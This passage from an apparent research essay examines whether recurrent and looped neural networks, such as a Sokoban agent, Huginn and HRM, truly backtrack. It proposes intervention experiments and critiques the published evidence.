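Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that the comparison was biased because the ramps in the model had to begin at a fixed time, while the steps could happen at any time. The monkeys probably used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a short ramp with a variable start could easily be mistaken for a step. They also argued that in experiments where monkeys respond when ready, the neurons do not stay in a neutral state until the end of slow decisions. Latimer,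 Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, replied that they had claimed only that stepping was a better statistical description of most of the neurons.

Later work has made the contrast less sharp. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and a nonlinear output, and it then accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. But for many neurons, the fitted ramps were so noisy that they were hard to distinguish from steps. Steinemann and colleagues avoided averaging over trials by recording up to 203 neurons at once. In single trials, the combined activity wandered and spread out much as a noisy accumulation process would. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single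 choice*, note that individual neurons could still behave differently, just as single birds may move differently while the flock turns.

Sokoban researchers have an easier task because they can record every activation in every run. They can calculate the lag within each run and average only the lags. They should also look at individual channels, since the sum of several path channels could decline gradually while each channel drops abruptly at a different tick.

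One drawback of aligning runs on the retraction is that *F*(*L*) will appear to build up beforehand if it shares random fluctuations with the plan's strength. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* discusses a similar effect in a model of the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity before a spontaneous movement. In this model, the build-up comes from averaging fluctuating signals backwards from the moment each one crosses a threshold. The signals had to rise to reach the threshold, so their average rises too. The experimenter should therefore also align the runs on *F*(*L*) and count how often no retraction follows.

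An inferred onset is more credible if it predicts something that wasn't used to infer it. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, used the activity of many neurons to estimate when a rat comparing clicks from its left and right made up its mind. Only clicks before that moment influenced the rat's choice. Stopping the Sokoban network's computation early offers a similar check, because the agent should make the old push only if it has to act before the inferred retraction. The agent can act only after every third tick, so this check could identify the move during which the retraction happened, but not the exact tick.

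## Which interventions separate a backtrack from its rivals?

Even if *F*(*L*) always appears before the left branch fades, the wall may cause both events separately. To find out, an experimenter has to change the signal while keeping the maze fixed, and vice versa.

### A two-by-two experiment

The design uses pairs of levels that differ in one wall. In the blocked version, the left branch of the example maze ends at L3. In the open version, it continues to the goal and is the shorter route, so it is the better branch to keep. The right branch reaches the goal in both versions.

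The experimenter waits until the decoded plan is *A* + *L*, then either leaves *F*(*L*) alone or reverses it. To reverse it, the experimenter holds *F*(*L*) at its open-branch value in the blocked version and inserts it in the open version.

| Explanation | Blocked, signal left alone | Blocked, signal suppressed | Open, signal left alone | Open, signal inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack | *L* goes, *R* grows from the junction | *L* stays | *L* stays | *L* goes, the corridor stays, *R* grows from the junction |
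| Unstable probe | Arrows switch, but the network planned *R* all along | Agent still goes right | Agent goes left, whatever the arrows show | Agent still goes left |
| Parallel candidates | *R*, already present, overtakes *L* | *R* still overtakes *L* | *L* keeps its lead | *L* keeps its lead |
| Recomputation | A new plan with *R* replaces *L* | The new plan still replaces *L* | A new plan also uses *L* | A new plan also uses *L* |

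All four explanations predict that the decoded plan changes from left to right in the blocked version without an edit. Only the backtrack explanation predicts that both edits reverse the outcome.

A restart triggered by *F*(*L*) or a switch to a complete stored route could also produce that result. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the corridor remains after the change and how far *R* extends before the edit.

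### Inserting a failure that did not happen

Suppression counts as successful if the left branch stays in the plan, but many kinds of damage could keep it there. An edit might freeze the path channels, hide the wall from the network or strengthen the left branch directly. Each of these would leave the plan unchanged without blocking a failure signal.

Inserting the signal on an open branch has to make *L* fade from its far end and *R* grow from the junction, while the corridor stays. Nothing on the board would cause the network to drop *L*, so if this happens, the inserted signal is the obvious cause. Random damage is unlikely to remove only *L* and leave the rest of the plan usable.

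The inserted signal needs a realistic size, because a large enough negative value would probably erase any plan. The experimenter can copy the signal from the blocked version of the same level at the same tick and insert it only at the end of the left branch. The important measurement is then at the junction, several squares from the edit. Holding the signal in place until *R* is several squares long would also help, because after a shorter insertion, a network with no record of failed branches might plan the left branch again.

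Insertion shows that the signal is sufficient for a retraction, but the network might drop blocked branches for some other reason in normal operation. Suppression is still needed to test whether the signal is necessary.

Taufeeque and colleagues forced wall activations to be positive, which tested only suppression. They do not report inserting a negative activation on an open branch. Bush and colleagues' "never" edits are not a substitute for that test, because they deleted planned moves directly.

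### Implanting a bad plan

An experimenter can also supply the commitment and see how the network responds. Taufeeque and colleagues have already written two workable routes into a starting hidden state. The same method could write *A* + *L* into the blocked version, using every channel that would normally hold the route.

To distinguish retraction from overwriting, the right branch should be long enough that a route through it takes many ticks to reach the junction. If the left branch fades well before the new route arrives, the new route didn't displace it. If the left branch stays until then, it was probably overwritten. The same implant should survive in the open version. If it doesn't, implanted plans may simply decay.

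Closing the right branch completely may be a less clean test than it seems, because the level would have no solution and the agent's plan might fade for reasons unrelated to the left branch. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that once a level is locked, the agent goes in cycles until time runs out.

Their steering experiments are weak evidence that the network rejects bad plans. Editing a box's planned direction seemed to work only when the new push did not lead to a simple deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box had to leave that wall to reach its target. This looks like a check on the implanted move, but contradictory information on the unedited squares may also explain it. Implanting a whole bad route, and a whole harmless one for comparison, would remove most of that ambiguity.

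### Blocking the signal on its way back

Another test stops the failure signal from travelling back along the path while leaving the wall's representation intact. In the Sokoban network, the kernels that carry this signal also extend the plan, so the experimenter has to remove only the negative values they carry instead of deleting the kernels.

The earlier toy calculation, with four squares between a target and a wall, shows how this differs from reversing the wall's sign. The table gives the values after many ticks.

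| Value the path receives from the wall | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (no edit) | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0 (negative values removed) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 (sign reversed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reversing the sign makes the wall support the path like a second target. If the negative values are removed instead, the wall neither supports the path nor erases anything. The path weakens towards its end but stays positive throughout.

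On the backtrack level, the experimenter would leave D3 negative, so the path still can't grow into the wall, but remove the negative values that the kernels carry from D3 towards D2. If the old path then survived, those values must normally help to remove it. If it faded anyway, the signal might have reached the junction another way, perhaps through other channels or the pooling step.

The edit should cover only part of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that negative contributions also stop a route from running past its target, so removing them everywhere could disrupt successful plans too.

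### Transplanting the hidden state

If the network's hidden state changes from "left branch planned" to "left branch rejected", moving it into another run should move the rejection too. The experimenter saves the hidden state of a blocked run at three moments and places each copy into the open version of the level at the same tick, with the agent in the same position:

- before *F*(*L*) appears, when a backtracking network should continue with the left branch;
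- after *F*(*L*) appears but before *L* fades, when it should drop the left branch even though that branch is now open;
- after *L* has gone, when it should continue with *R* if it remembers the rejection or *R* is already strong enough, and may otherwise return to *L*.

The middle transplant is the most informative because the network still holds the left-hand plan and the board no longer contains a reason to drop it. But a negative result would be hard to interpret. The Sokoban network recomputes its output gate from the board at every tick, so the negative value at the former wall may vanish before it spreads. The experimenter could prevent this by holding that value in place for a few ticks.

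Transplanting a whole hidden state also copies whatever the network has computed about walls and boxes, so a successful transplant shows when the relevant change happened but not which activations carried it. Copying only *F*(*L*) narrows down the activations, and amounts to the insertion test with a signal at the size the network normally produces.

### A transplant study of search in graphs

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) used transplants to follow a search through a graph. Each problem lists one-way connections between nodes, and the task is to identify which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a given starting node. Each connection on the correct route counts as one hop.

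They trained five small transformers from scratch on 400,000 problems with 3 to 6 hops, then tested them on problems with 7 to 12. All five had the same four-layer backbone:

- Direct answers at once.
- Chain-of-Thought writes out the route first.
- Pause-token receives six identical learned tokens before it answers.
- Full-latent has six latent thoughts, as in Coconut, and can still consult the problem when it answers.
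- Bottleneck-latent has the same six latent thoughts but can consult only those thoughts when it answers.

Neither latent model was trained on worked routes. On the longer problems, Bottleneck-latent was the most accurate, slightly ahead of Full-latent, and Chain-of-Thought was the least accurate. The non-latent models relied partly on shortcuts, such as the number of connections into each candidate.

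For the transplants, Cheng and Zhang built a second version of each problem by swapping the destinations of two connections at a chosen depth, one on the correct chain and one on a matching wrong chain. The starting node, the labels, the order of the statements and the number of connections at each node stayed the same, but the correct answer changed from one candidate to the other. They ran the model on both versions, replaced one latent thought in the original run with the thought from the same step of the swapped run, let the model recompute the later thoughts, and counted how often its answer changed to the other candidate.

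The later steps could still use the original connections, which makes the timing informative. Suppose the swap is four hops from the start. A thought taken before the search reaches that depth is unaffected by the swap, so the model should continue along the original chain and keep its answer. A thought taken afterwards already contains nodes on the other chain, so the model should follow them to the other candidate. Shallow swaps should therefore redirect answers from early steps onward, while deep swaps should do so only at late steps.

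Bottleneck-latent showed this pattern clearly. Full-latent showed it less clearly, perhaps because that model can return to the problem when it answers, and Pause-token did not show it. Pause-token resembles Aswal and colleagues' fixed-token control, which did show their supposed sign of parallel search. The transplants are therefore much better evidence that the latent thoughts carry the search forward.

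Six thoughts are enough for problems of up to 12 hops, so the recurrent search does not advance exactly one hop per thought. Bottleneck-latent also kept its accuracy with five or seven thoughts instead of six, whereas Full-latent got worse with five and Pause-token got worse with seven.

Cheng and Zhang then looked for the parts of Bottleneck-latent that run the search. They replaced components one by one with their average outputs until 8 of 20 remained. On new problems with 7 to 12 hops, this reduced circuit chose the same candidate as the full model in 90.9 per cent of cases, compared with 55.8 per cent for random circuits of the same size. In 8-hop problems, transplants at depth 4 increased answers for the other candidate by up to 69.9 per cent in the full model and 63.9 per cent in the reduced circuit. The random circuits largely lacked this effect.

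In the reduced circuit, one attention head finds connections that start at the nodes in the current thought and retrieves the nodes where they end. Another component and the direct connection that carries the old state forward add this information to the next thought. This search extends many routes at once, so it resembles the parallel candidates in the two-by-two table more than a backtrack.

### Adapting the method to dead ends

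The swaps redirect two chains without closing either, so the study does not test how the model responds when a branch fails. This matters because of how the study measures the search frontier, which after *d* steps contains every node at the end of a route of exactly *d* connections. In the example maze, treated as a graph of one-way moves from the start, the frontier is L3 and R3 after nine steps and only R4 after ten. L3 drops out because it has no outgoing connection. A decoder that read only the frontier would show the left branch disappearing, even though the search never chose it or marked it as a failure.

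An experimenter could compare two graphs, one where a wrong branch ends at a chosen depth and one where it continues. A parallel search would reach the correct branch's nodes at the same step in both, while a backtracking search would start on the correct branch only after the wrong one ended. If the model backtracks, transplanting a thought from just after the dead end into its run on the graph with the longer branch should make it start on the correct branch earlier than usual.

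The correct answer would be the same in both graphs, so counting redirected answers would miss this effect. The experimenter would instead have to decode which nodes each thought contains. Cheng and Zhang caution that their results come from small models on an artificial task and may not hold for larger language models.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can produce the predicted change by pushing the network into a state it never reaches on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this happens in activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. The paper covers patches along a single direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations.

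Suppose two activations, *x* and *y*, describe the left branch. On blocked levels *x* is 1, and on open levels it is 0, but nothing later in the network uses it. A high *y* would make the network drop the branch, but *y* is 0 on every level. An experimenter patches the combination of *x* and *y* in equal parts from a blocked run into an open one. The change along that direction is

(*x*, *y*) = (0, 0) → (0.5, 0.5).

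The network now drops the branch because *y* has risen. The experimenter concludes that the direction carries the failure signal, although *x* has no effect and *y* never changes in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model. They think these directions are common inside the layers that process each token separately, and that patching the stream of activations between layers is less prone to the problem.

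Transplanting part of a hidden state can put a network in a state it would not reach naturally, even if every copied value is natural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

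Some unnatural states are harmless because they differ from natural ones only in ways that the rest of the network ignores. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive in normal operation but affect the output after an edit. The published edit on the backtrack level may have created an unnatural state, since it left the network with a route through a wall. This is a reason to check how the edit worked, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

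One way to check an intervention is to measure how far the edited state lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score a language model's answers, flags patched activations that are more than two standard deviations from normal. It then classifies a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. This rule would reject a genuine failure signal that was inserted at an unusual strength and changed the output as it should.

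An edited state's distance from natural states is also a poor guide to whether the edit is sound. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which edits depended on them. They then tested whether various measures could identify the successful edits that had worked through a planted pathway. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These misleading edits were, if anything, closer to natural states than the sound ones.

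Their alternative reruns the network after the edit, holding later activations within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. It was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

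For the Sokoban network, the natural comparison for an inserted failure is runs in which the network dropped a branch that really was blocked. The result is more credible if the inserted signal still removes *L* when later activations are kept within the ranges seen in those runs. For suppression, the ranges should come from open levels where the network kept the left branch.

It is unclear how often such illusions occur in practice, and Liu and Chen note that other researchers have disputed how common Makelov's version is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on individual units outside their normal ranges. The share was about 30 per cent for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but the optimisation that produced those edits was not allowed to use the genuine directions. Ordinary edits to known path channels are probably safer than edits optimised to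 change the output.

### Controls and sample size

A random edit of equal size shows how much any disturbance affects the plan, but it can be too weak a control. The Sokoban network has 96 output channels, and a random edit spread across all of them changes a given channel by only about a tenth of the edit's total size. A fairer control puts the whole edit into a different path channel. The experimenter should also make the original edit at irrelevant squares, such as those on an equally long route for another box. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new examples and patches from unrelated states.

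The experimenter should also vary the strength of the edit. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the best strength for each probe because strong edits could cause random actions and weak ones could do nothing. That makes sense for steering, but a backtrack should depend on a signal of natural strength. If *L* fades only when the inserted signal is three times as strong as any real one, the natural signal is probably too weak to cause a retraction. The experimenter should choose the strength on one set of levels and test it on another.

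An intervention should count as successful only if its effect extends beyond the square next to the edit. After suppression, the left branch should still be in the plan many ticks later, and the agent should walk into it if it has to act. After insertion, the agent should take the longer right branch even though the left one is open.

The number of cases needed depends mainly on how often the control edit succeeds. If *p* and *q* are the success rates of the real and control edits and *m* is their average, the usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

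*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)².

The constants correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With a success rate of 85 per cent, against 50 per cent for the control, the formula gives 27 cases per group. If the control's rate were 70 per cent, each group would need 121.

These should be separate levels, because neighbouring squares on one route tend to fade together and so aren't independent cases. The published wall edit had no control edits for comparison, which was probably a bigger weakness than its sample size. If Taufeeque and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals in the standard way, the intervals imply about 195 cases in long-term channels and 880 in short-term ones, enough to detect even the smaller difference.

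## Do answer reversals in latent-reasoning models pass these tests?

Cui and Ye report that Huginn, a language model that can reason without words, often favours one answer to a multiple-choice question and then switches to another before it writes anything. They call this backtracking. Their readings come from the model's own output, so they are easier to trust than a decoded Sokoban plan. But comparing them with the five conditions is harder, because an answer such as "fish" has no parts the model could keep or retract.

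### How a looped model reaches an answer

An ordinary language model passes its input once through a stack of layers to produce each token. A looped model first sends its hidden state through the same block of layers many times, which gives it more computation without more weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into a set of numbers *e*, four layers form the loop *R*, and two final layers, called the coda, turn the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. If *s*(*i*) is the hidden state after *i* loops, then

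*s*(*i*) = *R*(*e*, *s*(*i* − 1)),

where *s*(0) is random. With 32 loops, the computation is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep.

A loop in Huginn plays the same role as a tick in the Sokoban network, and both models receive their input again at each step. Geiping and colleagues chose the random start and the repeated input partly to encourage path independence, which would mean that the final answer doesn't depend on earlier ones.

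Sending the hidden state through the coda after any loop produces the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there.

### The reversals in Huginn

Cui and Ye wrote 260 four-choice questions covering facts, definitions, logic, arithmetic and deliberately misleading wording. They ran Huginn for 30 loops on each question, with the options in 25 random orders, and read the probability of every option after every loop. One question states that starfish aren't fish and asks what they are classified as. "Fish" becomes the most probable option, but "echinoderm" overtakes it in a later loop.

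They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three loops and then a different option, the final answer, also led for at least three. They report these results for questions with plausible wrong options (distractors).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases with at least one backtrack | 32% |
| Accuracy in those cases, compared with the others | 34% higher |
| Dropped answer was the distractor most similar to the question | 72% |
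| Dropped answer was the second most similar distractor | 22% |
| Dropped answer was the least similar distractor | 6% |
| New answer was correct | 52% |

They also made an easy version of each question, with distractors unrelated to the question. The probabilities kept changing for 54 per cent more loops on the original questions than on the easy ones. They write in their abstract that easy distractors shorten the exploration by 54 per cent, but the decrease from the original questions to the easy ones is only 35 per cent.

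### What the model's own output can show

This experiment didn't require training a probe, so the unstable-probe explanation mostly doesn't apply. But the decoded output still depends on where in the loop one reads the state. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded Huginn's state after each of the four layers in the loop while it did arithmetic. After the fourth layer, the coda produced almost nothing but numbers. When they skipped the coda and converted the same state directly into words, they got "friendships" and "impulse". After the first layer, the direct method gave numbers and the coda didn't.

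Blayney and Arroyo (2026) offer a likely reason in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In many looped models, each layer in the loop settles at its own fixed point, so the state differs from layer to layer even when each layer's state stays the same from one loop to the next. Cui and Ye avoid this problem by always reading the state after the fourth layer, through the coda.

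Their claim that every intermediate state is ready for decoding needs some qualification. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops during training, with an average of about 32. Their formula implies that only about 1 training step in 400 used five loops or fewer, and about 3 per cent used ten or fewer, so the coda was rarely trained on early states. Decoding an early state shows exactly what the model would answer if it stopped there, but the state may contain information that the coda uses badly and later loops use well.

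### Does leading for three loops amount to a commitment?

The rule sets no minimum margin. Cui and Ye describe an opening phase in which the four probabilities are roughly equal, so an option could count as a commitment by leading for three loops at 26 per cent. The rule also doesn't require later loops to depend on the leading answer, and in a path-independent model they might not.

It is also unclear whether each backtrack happened within a single run. Cui and Ye report all their results as averages over the 25 orders of the options, but they don't specify whether they counted backtracks before or after averaging. Averaging can produce a change that didn't occur in any single run, as it did for the timing of failure signals. In this invented example, the model settles on "fish" early in ten of the orders. In the other fifteen, it stays undecided until loop 10, then settles on "echinoderm".

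| Orders of the options | "Fish" / "echinoderm", loops 4 to 9 | "Fish" / "echinoderm", loops 10 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten orders | 0.90 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.03 |
| Fifteen orders | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.90 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.55 |

The average across runs passes the test for a backtrack, even though the model never drops an answer it has settled on. Counting reversals within each run would remove this problem. Some answers might still lead early because the model prefers, say, whichever option is listed first, but that wouldn't explain why the dropped answer is so often the distractor most similar to the correct answer.

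### The 72 per cent and the gain in accuracy

Cui and Ye compare the 72 per cent with a chance level of 25 per cent, because there are four options. But the three rows for dropped answers are all distractors, and they add up to 100 per cent. If the dropped answer is always a distractor, the chance level for the most similar one is a third. The result is still more than twice that, so Huginn's early answers do seem to be biased towards words that resemble the question.

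The total of 100 per cent leaves no room for cases in which Huginn dropped the correct answer, so either this never happened or the table omits it. If it never happened, the reversals did no harm, which would be surprising because extra thinking time sometimes made the Sokoban network's plan worse. If the table omits such cases, it overstates how consistently the model corrects errors.

The 34 per cent gain in accuracy is probably relative, from about 39 to 52 per cent. Under the rule, the new answer is the final one, so accuracy in the backtracking cases should be about 52 per cent. If the gain were 34 percentage points, accuracy in the other cases would be about 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

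Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises its answers. But the runs with a backtrack and the runs without one contain different cases. A run in which the model settles on a tempting wrong answer and never leaves it counts as having no backtrack, which lowers that group's accuracy whether or not revision helps elsewhere. It would be better to compare accuracy before and after each reversal in the same runs. If every dropped answer was wrong, accuracy in these cases rose from 0 to 52 per cent, a much larger benefit than the one they report, and the other 48 per cent went from one wrong answer to another.

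### A slower answer or a rejected one?

Cui and Ye identify no failure signal and edit no hidden state. They suggest that the model first retrieves something similar to the question, then checks it and corrects the mistake. The same readings would appear if the model only retrieved two answers at different speeds. "Fish" is an easy association with "starfish", and "echinoderm" takes longer to retrieve. Once its score is high enough, "echinoderm" becomes the more probable answer, and the probability of "fish" falls because the probabilities have to add up to 1. This could happen without anything in the model detecting that "fish" was wrong.

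The question lists all four options from the start, so the new answer can't be new in the sense the definition requires. The task also has no equivalent of the corridor in the example maze. At best, a reversal shows that the model switched answers because the first one failed, not that it returned to a branch point.

One of Cui and Ye's conditions could help separate rejection from displacement. They made a third version of each question by replacing the correct option with another distractor. With "echinoderm" gone, "fish" should keep its lead if a better answer normally displaces it, but lose the lead if the model rejects "fish". Cui and Ye report that the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 loops and that the model never committed to an answer. This is weak evidence for rejection, because they give average entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, and don't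 report how often an early leader lost its lead. The new distractor could also have attracted some of the probability.

A more direct intervention would be to save Huginn's state while "fish" leads and again just after it starts to fall, then insert each copy into a run on the version without "echinoderm". If the later state encodes a rejection of "fish", then "fish" should keep falling in the run that receives it, but lead for longer in the run that receives the earlier state. The experimenter might have to hold the inserted activations in place, as in the Sokoban transplants.

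### Little sign of staged reasoning

Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in the same model, Huginn. They gave it arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where a solver would first get 6 and then 7, and instructed it to give only the final answer. Huginn answered 19 per cent of 2,000 such questions correctly. From the correct ones, the researchers kept 67 in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits, then tracked how highly the model ranked each digit over 16 loops.

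In Huginn, the digits for the intermediate and final results rose quickly together, with the final result ahead. If the model worked in stages, the intermediate result should have risen first. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result overtook the final one in most examples. Lu and colleagues think this might mean that the model re-evaluates its answer using the intermediate result, but they leave the question to later work.

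More loops also improved accuracy only slightly on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, and then stopped rising. Under the same strict scoring, accuracy reached 24.9 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning.

These results don't directly contradict the reversals. A model can reject "fish" without computing an intermediate number, and Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden reasoning that their methods would miss. But the results make it less likely that Huginn runs a structured search over many kinds of problem, which is what Cui and Ye's conclusion suggests. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) is further evidence against such a search, since it finds that harder problems do not change how the outputs of eight looped models develop over the loops. Cui and Ye's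 contrary result may be due to the wrong options, which they made implausible to make questions easier.

### Predictions that keep alternating

A model's answer can also change because its hidden state never settles. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) shows a looped model whose state keeps circling through the same region while it works on a maze. The model's prediction is right in one part of that region and wrong in another, so its answer alternates between right and wrong for as long as the loops continue.

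The model is an equilibrium reasoner (EqR), a small network for mazes and Sudoku. Inui and colleagues ran it for 512 loops on mazes and 1,024 on Sudoku, then examined the last 64. They called a run settled if its hidden state barely changed from each of these loops to the next.

| Measure | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that did not settle | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| Unsettled runs whose prediction changed at least once | 96.4% | 83.0% |
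| Settled runs whose prediction changed at least once | 0% | 0% |

Cui and Ye's rule would count many such oscillations as backtracks. Suppose a model's leading answer alternates between "fish" and "echinoderm" every five loops, starting with "fish", for 30 loops. Each answer leads for more than three loops before the other replaces it, so the run counts as a backtrack whichever answer it ends on. But the model would not have rejected either answer, and "fish" would lead again if it kept running.

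Inui and colleagues also reduced the instability without changing the hidden states, by retraining only the output stage to use an average over all the loops so far. The share of unsettled Sudoku runs whose predictions changed fell from 96.4 to 16.9 per cent, but most of these runs then gave the same wrong answer throughout. Whether an observer sees a reversal evidently depends partly on how the model turns its state into an answer, even when the answer is the model's own.

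Oscillation probably explains only a minority of the reversals in Huginn. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that models that reread their input on every loop, including Huginn, settle on 98 to 100 per cent of tokens. That share may be lower on misleading questions, and Geiping and colleagues describe Huginn's state as "orbiting" on prompts that need numerical reasoning. Running Cui and Ye's questions for another 30 loops would take little compute and would show which reversals are oscillations, because an oscillating answer should flip back while a revised one should stay.

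### Sudoku in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sudoku is a better test than multiple choice because a solver should remove only some of the digits in a partly wrong grid. The solver fills in the digits that follow from the clues, guesses when stuck, and builds on the guess until two digits clash. It should then remove the guess and everything built on it, but keep the earlier digits.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that solves such puzzles. HRM has two modules. The low-level module updates its state several times while the high-level state stays fixed, and then the high-level module updates once. In the released version, a segment consists of four low-level and two high-level updates, after which the model can output a complete grid. It usually runs for up to 16 segments.

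Wang and colleagues trained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku puzzles that take a conventional solver an average of 22 wrong guesses each. They then decoded a grid at intermediate points and coloured the cells that broke the rules. They write that the model's strategy in Sudoku "resembles a depth-first search approach" and that it appears to backtrack at dead ends. In mazes, it appears to explore several paths at once and then eliminate the blocked ones, which sounds more like considering candidates in parallel than backtracking.

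They offer these as first impressions from pictures and leave a definitive answer to later work. The pictures include states from the middle of a segment, where training never required a readable grid, so some of the rule-breaking digits may be decoding errors. The difficulty of the puzzles isn't evidence of backtracking, because although a conventional solver has to guess and retract on them, another method might not.

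HRM has an obvious candidate for a failure signal. After each segment, a small output stage estimates whether the current grid is correct, and the model uses the estimate to decide whether to stop. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) found that this estimate changes early in mazes and over more steps in Sudoku. But a low estimate only makes the model continue. Like the Sokoban network's estimate of its reward, the estimate doesn't feed back into the hidden state, so it can't remove a digit. Miyanishi and Morimura also decoded Sudoku grids at intermediate points, but they describe these decodings as sanity checks rather than causal evidence.

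### Fixed points as guesses

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that HRM guesses. When they averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from segment to segment. In single puzzles it usually dropped a little, stayed level for many segments and then fell to zero almost at once. While the error was level, the hidden state often hovered around a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong grid. In some puzzles the state eventually jumped away and reached the solution, and in others it stayed near the fixed point.

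They changed the starting state to test how strongly these fixed points attract the model. In one puzzle, the model reached the solution in one or two segments when it started nearer to the correct fixed point. When it started nearer to the false one, it got stuck for a long and variable time, sometimes permanently. They conclude that HRM adopts the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state.

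HRM's behaviour before the sudden improvement counts against backtracking, because it stays near the same wrong grid, whereas a depth-first solver would try one continuation after another. The sudden improvement doesn't by itself count against backtracking. A depth-first solver that has guessed wrongly also makes no visible progress until it corrects the guess, and then the remaining digits may follow quickly.

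Ren and Liu also counted the conflicts in the decoded grids. Each extra copy of a digit in a row, column or box adds 1, so a row with three 5s adds 2, and a legal grid scores 0. The count had a shallow minimum at the false fixed point. Along a straight line from there to the correct fixed point, it rose slightly and then fell to 0. The false grid contained conflicts for as long as the model stayed there, so conflicts alone were not enough to make it leave. A failure signal might build up slowly, or something unrelated to the conflicts might cause the jump. Ren and Liu call it premature to conclude that the model minimises this count.

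The jump looks more like a move between two complete candidate solutions than the removal of a guess. But a segment contains six updates of four layers each, or 24 layers of computation, so a short search could begin and end inside it. Tracking which digits survive the jump, update by update, would help distinguish the two. A backtrack should keep digits that follow directly from the clues, as well as any arbitrary but harmless choice made before the bad guess, if the puzzle allows one.

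Ren and Liu's remedies fit the guessing account. Renaming the digits leaves a Sudoku logically unchanged, yet voting across nine renamed copies raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 per cent. Training on partly solved puzzles and adding votes from earlier versions of the model raised it further, to 96.9 per cent. A thorough search would depend much less on the names of the digits, although any search that stops after 16 segments could benefit from several attempts.

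### Removing the signs of a broken rule

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, came closer to testing a failure signal. They trained linear probes to detect whether the digit in a cell repeats one in its row, column or box. At the last segment, the probes on the high-level state were right for 88.3, 87.8 and 87.5 per cent of cells. These scores are hard to judge without knowing what share of cells broke no rule.

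To find out whether the model uses this information, Rodrigues and Kang removed it. If *z* is the hidden state of a cell and *w* the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

*z*′ = *z* − (*z*·*w*)*w*,

which leaves nothing for that probe to read. They compared the effect with that of removing random directions. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. By contrast, setting the whole high-level state to zero at the last segment lowered the accuracy per cell by 26.0 percentage points. A larger set of features found by another method, sparse autoencoders, gave a similar result. Removing the 50 most active features cost 3.63 points on Sudoku, and removing 50 random ones cost 3.40.

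The probe result is the closest thing to a dependence test in these models, and it is negative, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test would provide. The model may represent a violation in several directions at once, so removing one would leave the others, and it can detect the clash again from the digits at the next update. Blocking a failure signal should also make a particular wrong digit stay longer, but Rodrigues and Kang measured overall accuracy, and a change in a few cells could be too small to see in that average. A direct test would require waiting for a clash, suppressing every readable sign of it for several updates, and tracking the digits involved.

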